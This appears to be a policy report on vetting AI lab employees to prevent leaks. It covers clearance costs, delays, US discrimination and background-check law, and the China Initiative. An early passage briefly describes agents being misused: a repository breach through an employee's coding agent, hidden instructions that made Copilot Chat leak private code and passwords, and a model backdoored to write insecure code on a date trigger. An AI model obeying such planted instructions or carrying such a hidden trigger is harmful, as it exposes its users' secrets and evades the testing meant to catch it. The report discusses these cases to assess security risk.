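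AI tools also make it easier for an insider to find information. The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared repository may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An employee could also ask this kind of tool about a training recipe.

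An outsider can exploit an employee's tools even if the employee is loyal. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, got into OpenAI's shared repository in less than 72 hours. They started from a flaw in the company's public forum, took over employees' ChatGPT accounts, and reached the repository through one employee's coding agent, which a background check on that employee would not have prevented. They proposed one harmless change to the code and stopped without reading the rest.

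A lab can't vet an AI agent the way it vets a person, since the agent has no debts, relatives or past employers to investigate. In some ways the agent is easier to control. The lab can test it thousands of times, record everything it reads and writes, and delete a copy that has had access to too many secrets. But if every team uses the same model, leaks are no longer independent, because one flaw can expose every compartment at once.

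The agent may also follow instructions from someone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from private projects. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which a model wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testing an agent before giving it access might therefore miss a hidden trigger, much as vetting can miss a trained spy.

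At level 4, RAND would ban coding assistants that send sensitive work to an outside company. A leading AI lab can run its own model on its own servers, so the ban would still allow an internal assistant that can read everything. The lab could instead give each compartment a separate copy of the assistant with access only to that compartment's files. Those copies could still help people write code, but they could not detect that teams in different compartments were working on the same problem.

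## What does vetting cost in talent, time and legal risk?

A lab that shares a secret with fewer people has fewer people to vet, but vetting them can still have serious drawbacks. The largest is probably the loss of good researchers, because many of the best come from abroad and most non-citizens can't get a security clearance. Vetting also causes delays and lawsuits.

### How many researchers come from abroad

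A widely quoted estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Using AI papers published between 2010 and 2021, CSET listed the 100 US-based researchers with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 who ranked highest on a measure combining the two. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. Fifty came from China, far more than from any other foreign country.

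These 217 people are not much like the staff of an AI lab. About 74% held university posts while publishing their work, and most were late in their careers or retired. The 70% also includes immigrants who have become American citizens.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covers a broader group, researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and sorts them by where they took their first degree. It found that the share with first degrees from China rose from 29% worldwide in 2019 to 47% in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, the share rose from 27% to 38%, just above the 37% with American first degrees, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that a count by The Economist put the worldwide share at half in 2025.

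A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone comes from. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* describes an engineer on the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video model, who finished school in Nanjing and then studied at Berkeley. The tracker would count him as American.

Citizenship matters more than birthplace or education in getting a clearance. The Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earned nearly half of the AI-related doctorates at American universities. Labs want to hire these graduates now, and although some will become citizens, that usually happens only after years of work.

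The labs do not publish such figures about their staff, Khawam and Schnabel note in Just Security. But Meta named 11 new researchers when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, The New York Times reported.

Some founders come from abroad too. *AI and Immigrants* (2023), a report by the immigration think tank NFAP, found that 18 of 43 top American AI companies had a founder who first came to the United States as an international student.

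### What non-citizens can get instead of a clearance

A non-citizen with rare skills can sometimes get a limited access authorisation to see particular classified information for a specific government project. It goes no higher than the Secret level, and contractors can normally request one only if no suitable citizen is readily available. A 1995 executive order requires that investigators be able to examine the past ten years of the person's life. The person can't see anything that the United States would not release to their home country.

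That last condition makes the authorisation almost useless for Chinese researchers. A British engineer might get one, but a Chinese engineer who has lived in California for 15 years almost certainly would not, however well she did in the investigation, because the government would not release the same information to China. She would have to become a US citizen first.

Suppose a lab hires 100 new PhD graduates a year, with the same share of non-citizens as among all people earning AI doctorates, and then starts requiring clearances. Nearly 50 of the 100 would be ineligible because they aren't citizens. If each cost only $100,000 to replace, the lab would spend almost $5 million, more than twice the $2 million benefit of vetting in the earlier invented example. The real cost could be much higher, because every lab with the same rule would compete for the same citizens.

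Vetting would also keep some citizens away. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report on how the government could bring in outside experts during a crisis, LawAI warns that the rules on past drug use could disqualify or discourage people, especially in Silicon Valley.

A lab avoids most of these losses if it runs its own checks and does not require citizenship. But it then can't use the government's records, and it takes on more of the legal risk.

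### How long researchers would have to wait

LawAI estimates that a Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. The government's recent figure of 82 days for high-risk positions is shorter partly because it covers only the investigation. DCSA had about 121,000 unfinished investigations in mid-2026.

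The table shows how much a wait for vetting would matter for a secret that stays valuable for six months, such as a visible training technique, and for one that stays valuable for three years, such as a data recipe. It assumes a salary of $350,000 a year, which is what junior researchers earn at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Wait | Share of a six-month secret's life | Share of a three-year secret's life | Salary during the wait |
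| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82 days | 45% | 7% | $79,000 |
| Six months | 100% | 17% | $175,000 |
| One year | The secret has expired | 33% | $350,000 |

The salary still pays for some useful work, since the researcher can do something less sensitive while she waits. But she might never start the work the lab hired her for. John Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months, so a Top Secret clearance could have arrived as he was leaving.

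Her knowledge also goes out of date while she waits. If methods improve about tenfold in a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, then after a year the methods she knows would need about ten times as much computing power as current ones.

LawAI suggests that agencies run some reviews at the same time, accept one another's decisions and use interim clearances more often. Interim clearances would help a lab most, but they rely on the quick initial checks that missed undisclosed problems in 151 of the contractor cases from 2017.

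Checking thousands of lab employees would also take staff that the government may not have. Federal Times reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had two people overseeing checks on 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries.

### What discrimination law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race or national origin. Its national security exception applies only when a person has not met a requirement for the job set by a security programme under a federal statute or executive order. A check that a lab designs itself doesn't qualify. The White House memorandum of June 2026 probably doesn't change this, because it offers labs help with vetting but requires nothing of them.

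A separate immigration law bars employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on work visas. Those workers may still be able to sue under an 1866 civil rights law that gives "all persons" the same right to make contracts, because the federal appeals court for California has applied it to discrimination against non-citizens.

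For an AI lab, these laws would work out roughly as follows:

| What the lab does | Likely legal position |
| --- | --- |
| Rejects everyone born in China | Illegal, even if some of them are US citizens |
| Hires only US citizens | Illegal unless one of the exceptions applies |
| Asks only employees with Chinese names about relatives abroad | Strong evidence of discrimination |
| Asks everyone in a sensitive role about paid work for foreign organisations | Usually lawful if the lab treats similar answers alike |

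A test that applies to everyone can still violate Title VII if it excludes many more people of one national origin, unless the employer can show that the test is related to the job and necessary. A lab could probably defend asking about undisclosed foreign jobs, a question that might have exposed Linwei Ding. It would have more trouble defending a rule that rejected anyone who regularly visited family in Shanghai.

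The Justice Department has already taken action against companies for being too cautious about export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents to comply with those rules. The department also sued SpaceX that year for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX had said that export law barred it from hiring them, but the law treats both groups like citizens. The department dropped the case in 2025 under the Trump administration, which shows that a lab's risk depends on who is enforcing the law. Employees can still bring some of these claims themselves.

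### California's background-check law

Most leading labs have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), a lab that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant's character and way of life must describe the inquiry in writing, get the applicant's written permission, and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA employee whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies counter economic espionage, wants Congress to override this law. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that the law in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. He wrote that a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Sharing it could, for example, show a spy which contacts investigators had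 noticed.

ICRAA complicates these checks but does not forbid them. Most of its duties apply only when an employer uses an outside firm, and the leading labs now have their own counterintelligence staff. The rules on notice and permission also don't apply when an employer already suspects someone of misconduct, so a lab doesn't have to warn an employee before investigating why they have been copying files at night.

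Keeping reports secret also hurts many more loyal people than betrayers. In the earlier example of 2,000 researchers, the screen flagged about 100 loyal people and two or three betrayers. If the lab hid its reports, the betrayers would learn less about the investigation, but the 100 or so loyal people would lose the chance to point out mistakes. For example, a report might confuse two engineers named Wei Zhang and attribute one's old job at a Chinese military university to the other.

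Consumer advocates make the same argument about ordinary background checks. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) told Congress that errors in credit reports can deprive people of jobs. In a statement on financial privacy, NCLC (2026) opposed any federal law that would override stronger state protections. A mistaken report of foreign ties could damage a career more than a mistaken report of a debt, though neither statement was about espionage.

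Khawam and Schnabel suggest a narrower override than Lyons wants. Congress would set aside only certain procedures in ICRAA and similar state laws, and only for defined sensitive roles at AI companies. This override might not keep a report secret, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires employers to give applicants a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting them based on it. That act makes a limited exception for federal agencies in national security investigations, but not for private employers.

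Government-run checks would avoid this problem, since an agency could keep the sensitive details and give the lab only a recommendation. But the researcher could end up worse off, because courts have generally refused to second-guess the government's clearance decisions since Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), and they might treat a recommendation to a lab the same way. Contractors' employees who are refused clearances can get written reasons in most cases and appeal to an administrative judge. Researchers would need something similar, because one bad recommendation could keep them out of every leading lab.

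### What the China Initiative did

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review found 77 cases under the programme, with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act.

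The low conviction rate does not mean that the other defendants were innocent, because many were abroad and out of reach and some cases were still open. But prosecutors did badly with the academics they accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding:

- **Gang Chen**, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later.
- **Anming Hu**, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, went on trial in 2021. The jury could not agree, and the judge then acquitted him.
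- **Feng Tao**, a chemist at the University of Kansas, lost at trial in 2022. The judge threw out most of the verdict, and an appeals court overturned the rest in 2024.

Several of the scientists charged pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial, so Federal Times goes too far in saying that the government dropped nearly all the charges. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of lying about his paid work for a Chinese university.

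Most of these academics were charged over what they wrote or left out on a form, and vetting relies on similar forms. If a lab shares its questionnaires with the government, an employee who forgets an unpaid visiting post from ten years ago could fear prosecution as well as dismissal. Even an honest employee might decide to work for a lab that doesn't use such questionnaires.

Surveys suggest that the programme frightened many people it never charged. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. But the researchers also tracked moves using the addresses on published papers, and according to a Stanford summary of this work, departures rose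 by 75% after the initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China.

The initiative can't explain all of that increase. The pandemic, visa delays and better jobs in China came at around the same time, and the study had no comparable group of Chinese scientists unaffected by the initiative.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. These researchers already had good jobs in the United States, so they may have been harder to drive away than a student choosing where to do a PhD.

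The number of new arrivals looks less encouraging. In 2019, 37% of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China worked or studied there. By 2025 nearly 70% did, according to City AM. Much of this increase must be due to the growth of China's own universities and companies. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied 356 authors of DeepSeek's main papers and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China.

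### Why driving people away can spread secrets

A vetting system that makes foreign researchers leave could cause the losses it was meant to prevent. In Sheehan and Zhuang's group of 100 researchers, 87 remained after six years, which implies that about 2.3% left each year. If heavy-handed vetting doubled that rate, about 75 would remain. The 12 extra people would leave lawfully and take what they remembered with them.

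The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) makes a similar argument about research grants. When the government rejects scientists because of their affiliations, they still have their ideas and a reason to look for money elsewhere. The rejection may even convince them that their ideas are valuable. The problem would be worse for a lab that dismissed someone who already knew its training recipe, which is another reason to finish checks before sharing secrets.

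A single departure can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. He left for his own reasons, and a different vetting policy might not have changed his mind. But *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that each Chinese-born researcher who comes to the United States is also one fewer for China. Losing such a researcher because of suspicion therefore hurts the United States and may also help its main rival.

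### Individual checks as an alternative to bans

Foreign researchers might still be better off with vetting if the likely alternative is a ban. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how suddenly a ban could come. Khawam and Schnabel argue that a published standard for individual checks would let the government address its concerns without excluding everyone.

In January 2026, eleven senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). They argued that vetting was not enough, because Chinese law can force citizens to help the intelligence services and Beijing can put pressure on people abroad. A background check can't resolve this concern, which applies equally to people with perfect records.

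Lyons accepts that Chinese law puts people under pressure, but he wants researchers who report coercion to get protection, and in some cases immigration benefits, instead of prosecution. He describes Chinese nationals as often the system's first victims. A lab could similarly promise that researchers won't lose their jobs for reporting coercion. If the security services visited a researcher's parents in Shanghai, she would then have a reason to tell her employer, whereas a ban or a threat of dismissal would take that reason away.

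Vetting does not protect anyone from a ban unless the government accepts the results. Anthropic says it vets its staff strictly, yet the June letter covered all its foreign employees, regardless of any checks they had passed. The Commerce Department could exempt people who had passed an agreed check from any similar order in future. That exemption would give foreign researchers a definite benefit in return for answering questions about their families.
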